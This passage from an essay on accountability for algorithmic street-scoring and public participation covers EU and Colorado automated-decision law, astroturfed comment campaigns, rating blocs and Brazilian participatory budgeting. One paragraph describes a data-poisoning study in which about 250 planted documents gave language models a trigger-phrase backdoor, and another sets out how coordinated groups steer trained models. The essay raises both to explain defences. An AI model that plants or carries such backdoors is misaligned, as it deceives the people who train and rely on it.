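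A company can try to avoid these rules by separating the score from the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A bank received one applicant's score and refused the loan. SCHUFA would not explain the calculation in detail and argued that the bank had made the decision.

In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case.

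The court wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the bank could point to an employee who had signed it, and SCHUFA could say it had merely supplied a number. The applicant could then get no explanation from either, since the bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The ruling puts duties on the organisation that can explain the number. The court did not specify how often a bank must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them, so there will be disputes about lenders who sometimes depart from the score.

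In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (2025), the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the person was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in terms they could understand. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could show how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

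A similar explanation would help with streets. The resident could be told, "With a ramp at each end, Station Road would have scored 2.6." She would learn what the model responds to, and she might notice that the ramps already exist. If she thinks ramps get too much weight, her complaint is about the criteria or the aggregation rule, and this explanation would not settle it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions as a list of circumstances in which they are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision instead. The proposed wording does not redefine "decision", so the reasoning in SCHUFA should still apply. The EU's AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of individual decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, such as those for hiring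 or public benefits, but its list does not include choosing which street to repair.

### Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act

Colorado has gone further than the EU in covering decisions that a human makes with a model's help. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about people's access to education, jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits.

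The Act applies when a system's output "materially influences" such a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. Clerical uses do not count. California's new rules, which start on the same day, are narrower. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they apply only if a business uses the output without human involvement. They do not apply if a reviewer understands the output, weighs it with other information and can change the decision.

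Suppose a city pays a nonprofit to award grants for wheelchair ramps at people's homes. Software ranks the applicants by predicted need, there is money for 40 ramps, and an employee turns down the applicant in 41st place. If the ranking materially influenced that refusal, the nonprofit would owe the applicant:

- a notice before the decision that it uses such a system, which can be a prominent public notice;
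- within 30 days of the refusal, a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it;
- instructions for correcting inaccurate personal data;
- a chance for "meaningful human review", to the extent that this is commercially reasonable.

The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and the training to review it. They must look at the primary evidence, such as the application and a doctor's letter, rather than default to the software's output. They also need to know the system's purpose and limitations, and the main factors behind the result.

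The applicant could therefore correct a record that wrongly said she lived on the ground floor. The Act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores", so if the model had underestimated her need, she could not insist on a new ranking. A reviewer could still award her the grant, which would indirectly remedy the model's error in her case. The Act gives her no way to dispute the criteria for need or the nonprofit's use of the model.

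### The state of Colorado's rules

The Act leaves much of the detail to the attorney general. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026, but that they were not yet final in early December. Under these rules, a score or ranking is presumed to have influenced a decision if the deciding organisation reviewed it before or during the process.

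The nonprofit could rebut this presumption with evidence that its employee had independently analysed substantial other information, and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. Examples of decisions that went against the software would help. The nonprofit could not rebut the presumption if the employee just funded the first 40 names. If an applicant asks for human review, the organisation has to confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and the reviewer may not use AI to help.

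Businesses think the presumption is too broad. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about an October draft, objected that it would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. That is true, but the organisation knows how its employees decide and the applicant doesn't, so it seems fair to ask the organisation for the evidence. The privacy group EPIC, by contrast, complained that many of the draft rules would let organisations keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

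Enforcement may matter more than either complaint. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and it gives people no new right to sue. He normally has to give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before he can act. For the budget year in which the Act takes effect, legislators assumed that his department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law in April 2026. Staney says a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Organisations in Colorado will therefore have legal duties from 1 January that nobody can yet enforce.

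### Decisions about places

None of this would help the Station Road resident much, because the street map scores places, not individuals. Colorado's Act covers technology that processes personal data to help make a decision "concerning an individual", and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions also protect individuals. Both laws could apply if a lender used the score of an applicant's street to set the terms of a mortgage, but they would not help that applicant object if the city used the same score to rezone the street.

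American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In Londoner v. Denver (1908), the city had charged particular landowners for paving a street, and the Supreme Court held that they were entitled to a hearing where they could argue and offer evidence. In Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization (1915), the state had raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. The court held that the owners had no right to individual hearings because a measure affecting so many people is a matter for politics.

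The line is reasonable because a city could not give every resident a hearing on a zoning map, and one person's circumstances rarely decide whether the map is sensible. Voters are supposed to hold the council to account instead, but they may never learn that the photographs of their district were too dark to score. An error like that can affect thousands of people so slightly that nobody has enough at stake to pursue it, even if the total harm is larger than that of a wrongly refused grant.

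### Montréal's resident panels

The Montréal proposal tries to fill this gap with "deliberative cells", the standing resident panels that would maintain the city's register of criteria. Residents could take complaints to the city and appeal to an independent body. A panel could recommend that the city pause a system, change it or return to an earlier version.

Mushkani illustrates this with an invented project to redesign a main road. The planning department wants to use street scores to choose which stretches get accessibility improvements first, and computer-generated pictures to discuss designs with residents. Before starting, the department must state which decisions the scores will inform and what it will not use them for. The panel then decides which criteria the city must report separately for each group.

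During the pilot, planners look for stretches with consistently low accessibility scores and stretches where the predictions for different groups differ. They weigh the scores alongside engineering and cost. Residents see the labelled pictures and the descriptions used to generate them. If people often give neutral answers about a type of picture, planners use site visits or discussions without images instead.

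If complaints come in from a neighbourhood with few usable photographs, the panel can recommend a pause. The city then either restores an earlier version or stops using the scores until it has redone the necessary work. A memo records the evidence, any version restored, which later documents need correcting, and how residents can respond. A pause can also follow if the model's results drift or if officials present the pictures as proof of public support.

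The proposal lets people dispute the criteria, the aggregation rule and the use of the model, which the individual rights mostly do not allow. It also lets them bring a challenge before the city commits money. But returning to an earlier version would not solve the problem in this example, because that version probably relied on the same thin set of photographs. The city would have to stop using the scores in that neighbourhood and send someone to look. A rollback also cannot undo construction, so the city should check which contracts relied on the faulty scores and delay any that it has not yet signed.

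The main weakness is that Mushkani does not clearly say who has "pause and rollback authority". The panel only recommends, which is placation on Arnstein's ladder. A council could give the panel's recommendations more force by ordinance. For example, a recommended pause could start automatically and last 30 days unless the council votes in public to end it. Elected members would keep the final say, but they could not ignore the panel by doing nothing.

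### Who has time to complain

Any system of appeals favours people with spare time, confidence and lawyers. The Houston teachers had a union, and established organisations brought the SyRI case. Few people would take a refused €10 phone contract to the EU's highest court, as the Austrian customer did. If a city corrects only the scores that people challenge, its map may become more accurate in wealthy districts and stay wrong elsewhere. The city could then distribute money less fairly than if nobody had been able to appeal.

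Group complaints reduce this problem. A tenants' association or disability group could file one complaint for a whole neighbourhood and share the cost of an expert. However, the people least able to complain alone may not have a group to complain with. The city should also apply what it learns from a complaint to everyone in the same position. If Station Road's score was wrong because its photographs were five years old, staff should rescore every street with photographs that old, whether or not anyone there complained.

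Counting complaints has the same flaw. Suppose the city reviews the map when ten complaints arrive from one district. A wealthy district might send twenty over a minor error, while a poorer one with a serious error sends four. Under Mushkani's "complaint clusters", the city would review the minor error and miss the serious one.

Automatic triggers are more promising because they do not depend on anyone noticing a problem. The city could suspend scores in any district where more than a fifth of the photographs are too dark or blurred to use. It could also send residents to rate a random sample of streets each year and pause the model if their ratings often differed from its predictions by more than half a point. The council would have to set these thresholds before anyone knew which districts would fail; otherwise officials could choose thresholds the model was sure to pass. Triggers also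 catch only the problems somebody thought to measure. Counting blurred photographs would not reveal that raters had left out harassment, so the city would still need complaints and a panel to hear them.

A pause can also do harm, because someone who opposes a project could use a complaint to stall it while wheelchair users wait for ramps. The city can limit this harm by pausing the use of the score but letting repairs go ahead where an inspection has already confirmed the need. If an inspector has found two ramps missing on Mill Street, a dispute over whether the street's score should be 1.9 or 2.2 shouldn't delay building them.

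## How organized groups can capture the result

Capture happens when an organized group controls a participatory process without representing the people whose views the process is meant to gather. A group that dislikes a city's street scores, for example, may get further by influencing the ratings the model learns from than by complaining about the scores. Unrepresentative turnout makes capture easier, because a small group can dominate a poorly attended meeting. Real people can also coordinate what they submit, and someone can submit comments or ratings under false identities. An official who sees only a total cannot tell which of these has happened, and checking for false identities does not fix an unrepresentative meeting.

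### Who speaks at zoning meetings

Some of the best evidence on turnout comes from Massachusetts, where the minutes of planning and zoning meetings often record who spoke and where they live. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) uses minutes from 97 cities and towns in the Boston area. It records what residents said about proposals for new housing and matches the speakers to voter records.

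About 15% of the comments supported the housing, while 63% opposed it. About 73% of the speakers owned their homes, compared with 46% of registered voters. Speakers were also older, more likely to be men and more likely to vote in local elections. The wider public seems to have been more supportive of new housing, since 58% of the state's voters voted in 2010 to keep a law that helps developers build affordable homes. The comparison is imperfect because people can support such a law and still oppose the building next door.

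Speakers at housing meetings can be unrepresentative even when nobody organizes them. The neighbours hear about the project and will have to live with the construction, while the people who would move in often live elsewhere and don't yet know they could live there. In a follow-up study, Einstein and colleagues found that speakers were still unrepresentative in much the same ways after the pandemic moved these meetings online, so the inconvenience of attending in person is not the whole explanation.

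If a town trained a model on these speakers' ratings of proposed buildings, the model would learn to give apartment blocks low scores, and the usual accuracy test would not reveal the problem.

AI may also change who takes part. *SB 1159* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026), an analysis of a bill on AI in public participation, describes Objector, a British service that scans a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and drafts letters and speeches. The couple who designed it had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans to turn a building near their home into a mosque. A similar tool could help a tenant with two jobs who has never had time to write to a planning board. But if most of its users would have objected anyway, it will make the imbalance worse.

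### More than 20,000 emails to an air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board rejected two rules meant to shift homes from gas heating to electric heat pumps. The rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for heat pumps, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% by 2036. District staff estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the rules, counted eight public working-group meetings and more than 100 outreach sessions over two years in its statement *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*.

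The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, whereas most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington, DC, company that sells advocacy software it advertises as AI-powered. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. Klink did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

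District staff had noticed that one message thanked the district's own executive officer for opposing a rule his agency had written, and that several others appeared to come from different people but shared a single CiviClick address. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the people named as senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

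Because 167 of the 172 people did not reply, the number of false messages among the 172 could be anywhere from 3 to 170. The replies therefore don't establish that 60% of the emails were fake, and the district was right to say that it could not draw a definitive conclusion.

CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. His denial does not explain why three people had never heard of the emails sent in their names. He also says that CiviClick contacted more than half a million people. If so, a response rate of about 4% would account for the emails, which is believable for a list of likely opponents. Many of the emails, perhaps most, may therefore have come from real people who agreed to send them.

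Other letters to the board show how real people coordinate. Most of the letters South Coast AQMD (2025) published share one text about the cost of refitting older homes and the strain on the power grid. One sender left in the organizer's instructions to fill in the highlighted areas. There is no evidence that these letters came through CiviClick. Copying a letter does not make someone's opinion insincere, but more copies give the board no new arguments. One writer had reworked the text to say that replacing working appliances would burden people on fixed incomes. That letter gave the board a reason to look into whether the rules should exempt these people, which the standard text had not.

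### Whether the emails changed the vote

Nobody has proved that the emails changed the result, although the reprint's headline says they did. According to the article, agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the board. In Campaigns & Elections' *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, Klink said they made "a massive difference in turning the tide". But that article was sponsored, and a consultant has an incentive to take credit for a win.

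The board was under other pressure too. A federal prosecutor had warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink says that almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. About 250 people joined the meeting in person or online. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), written by a supporter of the rules who watched the meeting, says that the speakers on both sides all seemed to be real people. Many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes, and one said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". He may have been thinking of the emails or of people he had met.

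Two members would have had to switch sides for the rules to pass. To show that the emails changed the outcome, an investigator would need to know how members had planned to vote before the emails arrived and which messages they read.

Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that 22 elected officials asked the state's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign. (An astroturf campaign pretends to be a grassroots movement.) The Sierra Club had campaigned for the rules. As of mid-March 2026, according to Takemura, no formal investigation had begun. The board had sent the rules back to a committee without a timetable.

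Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several communities receiving many seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where the air district was considering its own rules on gas water heaters, the San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people whose names were on emails they had not agreed to send. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had organized the email campaign using software from another company, Speak4.

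*Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, according to lobbying disclosures. The council would not say what the money was for. The ten disputed emails dated from 2025, so the payment does not show that Chevron funded them. But the payment became public only after district staff had recommended in spring 2026 that the board delay the rules by a year, which shows how late the public can learn who supports a campaign.

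### Fake comments and a fake count

The largest known case of false identities in American rulemaking began in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's report *Fake Comments* (2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake.

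The broadband industry had funded a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments. Its contractors were supposed to recruit supporters online, often by offering gift cards or entries in prize draws, but several of them made up people's consent. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about this. One 19-year-old student used software to submit about 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. The FCC repealed the rules that December. The comments may not have influenced its decision, but nobody could have used the totals to learn what the public wanted.

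A single commenter on Regulations.gov, the federal comment site, could inflate the comment count without inventing names by claiming to write for hundreds of thousands of people. When Marcum and Haddad tested this loophole in 2026 on a Bureau of Land Management proposal, the displayed count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

The agency that runs the site has since closed the loophole but left the old counts in place. The test proposal still showed 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted, and a maintenance order for one aircraft model showed 656,575 received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone inflated the aircraft figure. A gap can have an innocent cause, such as the Environmental Protection Agency's practice of posting one copy of a form letter to stand for thousands. But journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about federal grants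 when the true number was about 165,000. A politician who reads such a headline might treat comments as votes, although courts do not.

### How a bloc moves a score

A model trained on ratings has no headline count for anyone to question, so a coordinated group can be harder to detect. Suppose 12 residents rate a street from 1 to 5. All of them would give it a 3 if they acted independently, but some agree in advance to give it a 5.

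| Ratings | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 give 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| Nine give 3, a bloc of three gives 5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Five give 3, a bloc of seven gives 5 | 4.2 | 5 |

Three people can raise the average by half a point, which would have been more than enough to reverse the order of Mill Street and Station Road. They can't shift the median this way until they make up half the panel.

The median offers less protection when honest raters disagree. Suppose the nine independent residents give 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. Their median is 3 and their average is 3.2. Three extra 5s raise the median to 4 but the average only to 3.7. Inclusivity is the criterion that most needs protection, but the median would protect it least because people in Montréal disagreed about it most.

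A group that can alter the photographs as well as the ratings may achieve much more. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) analysed what happens when part of the population coordinates its training data. The group adds a signal, such as a blue planter, to all its examples and gives them the label it wants. It succeeds if the trained model then gives that label to other examples once someone adds the signal to them. For a model that learns the data's patterns perfectly, the group's success rate has a guaranteed minimum:

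success rate ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) ÷ α

- **α** is the group's share of the training data.
- **ξ** is the share of everyone else's data that already contains the signal.
- **Δ** measures how strongly that other data favours a different label where the signal appears, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a group supplies 1% of the photographs, puts a blue planter in each and rates them all 5. If blue planters appear in 0.1% of other people's photographs and Δ is 1, the worst case, the minimum is 1 − 0.001 × 99, or about 90%. Anyone could then get a top score for at least nine streets in ten by putting out a blue planter. The group succeeds because hardly anyone else has supplied evidence about blue planters. If blue planters appeared in 10% of the other photographs, the minimum would be negative and so guarantee nothing, though the group might still succeed.

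A real model learns imperfectly, which weakens the guarantee. But when Hardt and colleagues tested the idea on tens of thousands of freelancers' résumés, groups with less than 1% of the data could still steer the model. The Montréal street model would have been harder to manipulate this way, because the researchers took the training photographs themselves and the model received only broad categories such as plants and walls. A city that invited residents to upload and rate their own photographs would be more exposed.

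Even a group's percentage of the data can be a misleading guide to its influence. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported experiments on data poisoning, the planting of material in training data to change a model's behaviour. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish whenever the input contained a particular phrase. About 250 planted documents were enough for every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

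This doesn't mean that 250 false ratings could change every street's score. The planted behaviour was simple and appeared only after the trigger phrase, whereas ordinary ratings of the same street are still weighed against each other. But a city that trains a language model to sort public comments shouldn't assume that a few hundred planted comments among a million will have no effect. It should test the model for odd behaviour and limit who can add to its training text.

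### What each defence costs

Random selection is the best defence against both unrepresentative turnout and packed panels, because a group cannot volunteer its own members. If an organized group makes up 10% of a city's residents, it has about an 11% chance of getting three or more seats on a panel of 12 chosen truly at random, and about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a majority of seven or more.

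Most people invited to a citizens' assembly decline. In 2019 the organizers of Climate Assembly UK, which advised Parliament, sent invitations to 30,000 households and heard back from about 6%. From those replies they chose 110 people who matched the population on age, education, views about climate change and other characteristics. Matching corrects many imbalances, but the people who reply may still have more free time or more trust in government than those who don't. Organizers also have to pay for staff, travel and participants' time.

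A small random panel can also miss the people a project most needs. If 2% of residents use wheelchairs, a panel of 12 has a 78% chance of including none. The city can reserve places for wheelchair users and fill them randomly, but it needs a list of those residents to choose from. Recruiting through community organizations, as the Montréal researchers did, reaches people whom a letter would miss but gives those organizations some control over who does the rating.

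Weighting is cheaper because it works with whoever turned up. To make the Massachusetts speakers match registered voters on home ownership, an analyst would count each non-owner about three times as much as each owner. But tenants who spend an evening at a zoning meeting may not think like those who stayed at home, and weighting cannot supply the missing views. It can even help a bloc, since a landlord who persuaded five tenants to speak against a project would get the influence of about 15 owners.

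The obvious response to forged comments is to check senders' identities. An agency could email each sender a link and mark the comment as unconfirmed until they click it. Even an ordinary reply can expose a forgery. Takemura describes two county commissioners in North Carolina who replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, also sent through CiviClick, and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages. But a forger who controls the email address can click the link too. Mailing a code to the sender's home is safer, though it takes days and excludes people without a fixed address.

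Stricter checks can also frighten off people with good reason to be cautious, such as tenants criticising their landlord or immigrants without papers. California's open-meetings law lets people comment without giving a name. Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition cited this right in opposing the state's SB 1159, arguing that officials would have to question people to find out whether a comment was genuine. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection responded with amendments protecting people who use AI to help them take part.

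The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), nobody may knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send roughly as many as an ordinary person would. The ban probably covers fake ratings sent to a city's model as well as fake letters, but it applies only to deception that uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not have covered its emails even if someone had forged every name. Software that detects AI-written text can also miss letters forged by hand, and it can flag a letter that a genuine objector asked a chatbot to write.

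Limiting how much each person can contribute stops one enthusiast from dominating the data. The 18 people who trained the Montréal image generator supplied nearly 2,000 comparisons each on average. Anyone who did twice as many as the others would have had twice the influence. A cap of 500 comparisons per person would have prevented this but discarded about three-quarters of the data. Giving each person's answers the same total weight would keep more of it. Neither method works against someone with 50 false accounts, so limits do little without some identity check.

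Robust averages, such as the median and the trimmed mean, reduce the influence of extreme ratings. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest few ratings before averaging the rest. Dropping three from each end of the panel with a three-person bloc would bring its score back to 3.0. But the same rule would discard the ratings of three wheelchair users who gave a street a 1 because they could not get onto the sidewalk. The city cannot tell from the ratings alone whether three people conspired or share an experience that the others don't. A robust average therefore makes most sense when the panel is fairly uniform, or when the city calculates it separately within each group. Polis's formula, which measures agreement across opinion groups, does not solve this problem, because a bloc that votes together may become its own opinion group and gain something close to a veto.

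Publishing who organized the participants addresses the problem most directly. A city could ask anyone who recruits more than, say, 20 raters or commenters to state who paid for the campaign, how many people they contacted and what text they supplied. The city would publish the answers before the vote. The Bay Area district would then have known who was behind the emails in time to take that into account.

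Disclosure can endanger participants, though. In NAACP v. Alabama (1958), the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organization to hand over its membership list, because members had faced threats and lost their jobs when their names became known. A city should therefore publish the names of organizers and funders but not ordinary members. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?* shows how hard it is to balance disclosure against safety. The site, built by supporters of the Southern California rules, lets residents check whether anyone used their name. It could uncover many more forgeries than the district's 172 enquiries did, but it also makes it easy to look up neighbours who really did oppose the rules.

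### When organizing is legitimate

People without money or connections usually have to organize before officials will listen. In April 1977, disabled activists occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks because the government had delayed the rules for enforcing a 1973 ban on disability discrimination in federally funded programmes. The government signed the rules during the occupation. The protesters were a small, unrepresentative and highly coordinated group, and without such groups disabled people would have waited longer for the rules.

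Arnstein likewise thought partnership between citizens and officials worked best when the community had an organized power base, with leaders who answered to it and money to hire its own experts. A ban on coordination would hurt these community groups more than their opponents. A gas company, for example, has staff who can read a 200-page proposal during working hours, while the people who might get asthma from the pollution don't know they are at risk. Hardt and colleagues also present coordinated data as a way for gig workers to gain some power over the platforms they depend on, not just as a form of attack.

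Coordination alone is poor evidence of capture. A city should first check that the participants are real and agreed to take part, and remove any ratings or comments that fail this check. Whether the result has been captured then depends largely on whom the city says it represents. Suppose a cycling club persuades 40 of its members to join an open panel of 100 residents, and the panel rates Mill Street above Station Road. The club has done nothing dishonest. But if the city publishes the ranking as the view of all residents, it may actually be reporting the club's view.

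The city can test this by recalculating the ranking without the 40 members. If Mill Street still comes first, the club did not determine the result. If Station Road takes the lead, the city should ask a random sample of residents to rate both streets. If the sample agrees with the club, the members' ratings probably reflect what many other residents think, and the city has no reason to discount them. If the sample disagrees, the city should label the club's ratings as coming from cyclists and use the sample's ratings for the general score.

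The comparison sample has to come from the people the score is meant to represent. If a disability group recruits the raters for a wheelchair-access score, the city should compare their ratings with those of other wheelchair users, since most residents have never tried to get a wheelchair up a kerb. Comparing them with the general public would make almost any organized minority appear to have captured the score.

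Secrecy should count against a group, but a group may have a legitimate reason for it. A company that pays for a campaign and hides behind a residents' association is trying to mislead officials about whose interests are at stake. A tenants' group that won't name its members may only be protecting them from eviction. The tenants' group can still disclose that it represents tenants and who funds it, while the company's campaign would lose much of its force if it disclosed the same information.

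Some of what an organized group submits can be checked directly, so officials don't need to test whether the group is representative. If a cycling club reports that a drain cover on Station Road has a gap wide enough to catch a wheel, an inspector can measure the gap, regardless of who asked the members to report it.

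## What participatory budgeting shows about handing over authority

In participatory budgeting, residents propose and choose projects for a city to pay for. It does not need AI, but it shows what can happen when officials promise to act on residents' judgements instead of just collecting them. Brazilian cities began using participatory budgeting in the late 1980s, and researchers have since studied hundreds of them.

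### From a neighbourhood meeting to a new sewer

The best-known programme began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.2 million people in southern Brazil. The country had recently emerged from two decades of military rule, and fewer than a fifth of its households had a connection to a public sewer. The left-wing Workers' Party, which had just won control of the city, wanted to direct more money to poor districts and to stop politicians from trading public works for support. Gonçalves (2013), in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality*, describes a yearly cycle:

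1. Officials hold an assembly in each part of the city, open to all residents. They report on projects approved in earlier years, and residents list the investments they want and elect representatives.
2. Some of these representatives, called delegates, meet to rank each area's priorities.
3. Others, called councillors, work with officials to set the criteria for comparing areas. These give extra weight to projects that would help many people, to poor areas, and to areas that lack the service most.
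4. The mayor's staff and the councillors draw up an investment plan, taking account of what is technically and financially feasible.
5. The city's legislature votes on the budget.
6. Delegates and councillors monitor the building work and report faults or delays to the mayor.

In Porto Alegre, basic sanitation was the top budget priority in 1992 and 1993, and housing was the top priority in four of the five years from 2000 to 2004.

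In many newer programmes, residents submit ideas, officials screen them, residents vote on the ones that pass, and the city pays for the winners. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) contrasts this process with early programmes in which the city council chose the projects after discussions with citizens' representatives.

### Where officials keep a veto

Screening is the veto that residents are least likely to notice. Officials may have good reasons to reject an idea, such as the city not owning the land or the project costing more than the whole budget. But "not feasible" can also mean that a department dislikes the idea. Drawing on case studies, Gonçalves recommends making the screening criteria transparent and open to public debate, so that "technical" analysis does not distort what people asked for.

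According to *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025), residents of the Swiss city of Aarau proposed at least 161 ideas in 2023, and 33 reached the ballot. Some of the others may have been duplicates or impractical. Unless a city publishes its reason for rejecting each idea, residents cannot tell whether officials removed one that might have won.

The legislature has a veto too, although it may find a budget with public backing hard to reject. In Brazil the mayor decides whether to adopt participatory budgeting, and Gonçalves points out that the process can increase the mayor's power. Some authority may therefore move from the legislature to the mayor, with residents providing the justification. A planner who brings a "residents' model" to a council could gain the same advantage over the council.

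A mayor can ignore a project even after the legislature approves it, because Brazilian budgets permit spending but do not require it. But the process leaves a record of the promise, which residents can use against the mayor at the next assembly or election.

The money involved is also limited, usually to between 5% and 15% of a city's budget (Wampler and Touchton, 2014, *Brazil let its citizens make decisions about city budgets. Here's what happened*). Porto Alegre presented its entire budget for debate, but residents could decide only how to spend the uncommitted part.

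*Why has Participatory Budgeting Declined in Brazil?* reports that the number of Brazilian cities with a participatory budgeting programme peaked at 137 in 2004 and then fell. New fiscal rules had left cities with less to invest, and large projects often took longer than a mayor's term. According to the article, residents lost faith when cities did not deliver what they had chosen. Between 1996 and 2016, cities that spent more on investment were more likely to keep their programmes.

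Others blame the Workers' Party for losing interest after it won the presidency in 2002, but cities run by other parties abandoned participatory budgeting too. Porto Alegre's early years also suggest that delivering projects matters for turnout. Fewer than 1,000 people took part in the first two years, but 8,000 did in 1992, after the city had started to build what participants asked for.

### Health spending and infant deaths

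Gonçalves tracked 3,650 areas of Brazil, most of them single municipalities, from 1990 to 2004. Of these, 228 used participatory budgeting at some point. Gonçalves compared changes in spending and death rates in the areas that adopted it with changes elsewhere, allowing for the mayor's party and trends within each state.

Adopters of participatory budgeting spent about 3 percentage points more of their budgets on health and sanitation, compared with a 1990 average of 11%. They did not spend more overall, so the money came from other services, such as education and housing. Infant deaths fell by about 2 for every 1,000 infants, or 9% of the 1990 rate. The shift in spending is a plausible explanation, because residents asked for sewers and dirty water is a major cause of infant death.

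However, the adopters were already richer, more urban and better educated. When Gonçalves compared them only with areas of similar income or education, the spending effect fell to 2 points and the reduction in deaths to about 1 per 1,000. A comparison among adopters alone, based on when each started, gave a spending effect of 1.2 points and again a reduction of about 1 death per 1,000. These smaller mortality estimates were only weakly significant, so chance is harder to rule out.

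Other researchers disagree about whether the spending improved people's lives:

| Study | Cities compared | Spending | Results for residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonçalves | 3,650 areas | More on health and sanitation | 1 to 2 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 |
| Wampler and Touchton | 250 largest cities | More on sanitation and education | Infant mortality almost 20% lower after more than eight years |
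| Boulding and Wampler | 220 largest cities | Slightly more on health and education | Little measurable change |
| Hamilton | 562 cities with over 50,000 people | More on health and sanitation, less on education | No gain in sanitation or general welfare |

The 20% figure applies to cities that kept their programmes for more than eight years. Those cities may also have had more money to invest and more stable governments, both of which could help infants survive. Wampler and Touchton allowed for other political and economic differences, though they may not have captured all of them. *Public engagement for public health* (2020) also reports lower infant mortality, especially where the programme had become institutionalised.

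Wampler also wrote the more sceptical *Voice, Votes, and Resources* with Carew Boulding. The only improvement they found was a small fall in poverty, according to Larsen's *Participatory budgeting no ‘magic bullet,’ study finds*. Boulding told Larsen that the programmes were still worthwhile because they increased people's confidence in government, but that inflated expectations could be politically damaging.

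Hamilton (2014), in *Is Participatory Democracy the Answer?*, found no improvement from participatory budgeting in the share of homes with sewers, piped water, rubbish collection or electricity. Cities that adopted it seemed to do worse than other cities on some welfare measures. But most of these differences shrank or disappeared when Hamilton compared early adopters with cities that adopted later, which were probably more similar to them.

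Some of the apparent harm also came from different starting points. Illiteracy among children aged 11 to 14 fell 13 points, from 16.2% to 3.2%, in cities without participatory budgeting. Cities that adopted it started at 8.3%, so they could not have matched that drop even if every child had learned to read.

No randomised trial has settled whether participatory budgeting affects outcomes such as health and poverty. *The impact of participatory budgeting on health and wellbeing*, a review of evaluations, lists only observational studies of these effects. There is fairly good evidence that participatory budgeting changes spending. It may also have saved infants' lives, but a city should not adopt it expecting that result.

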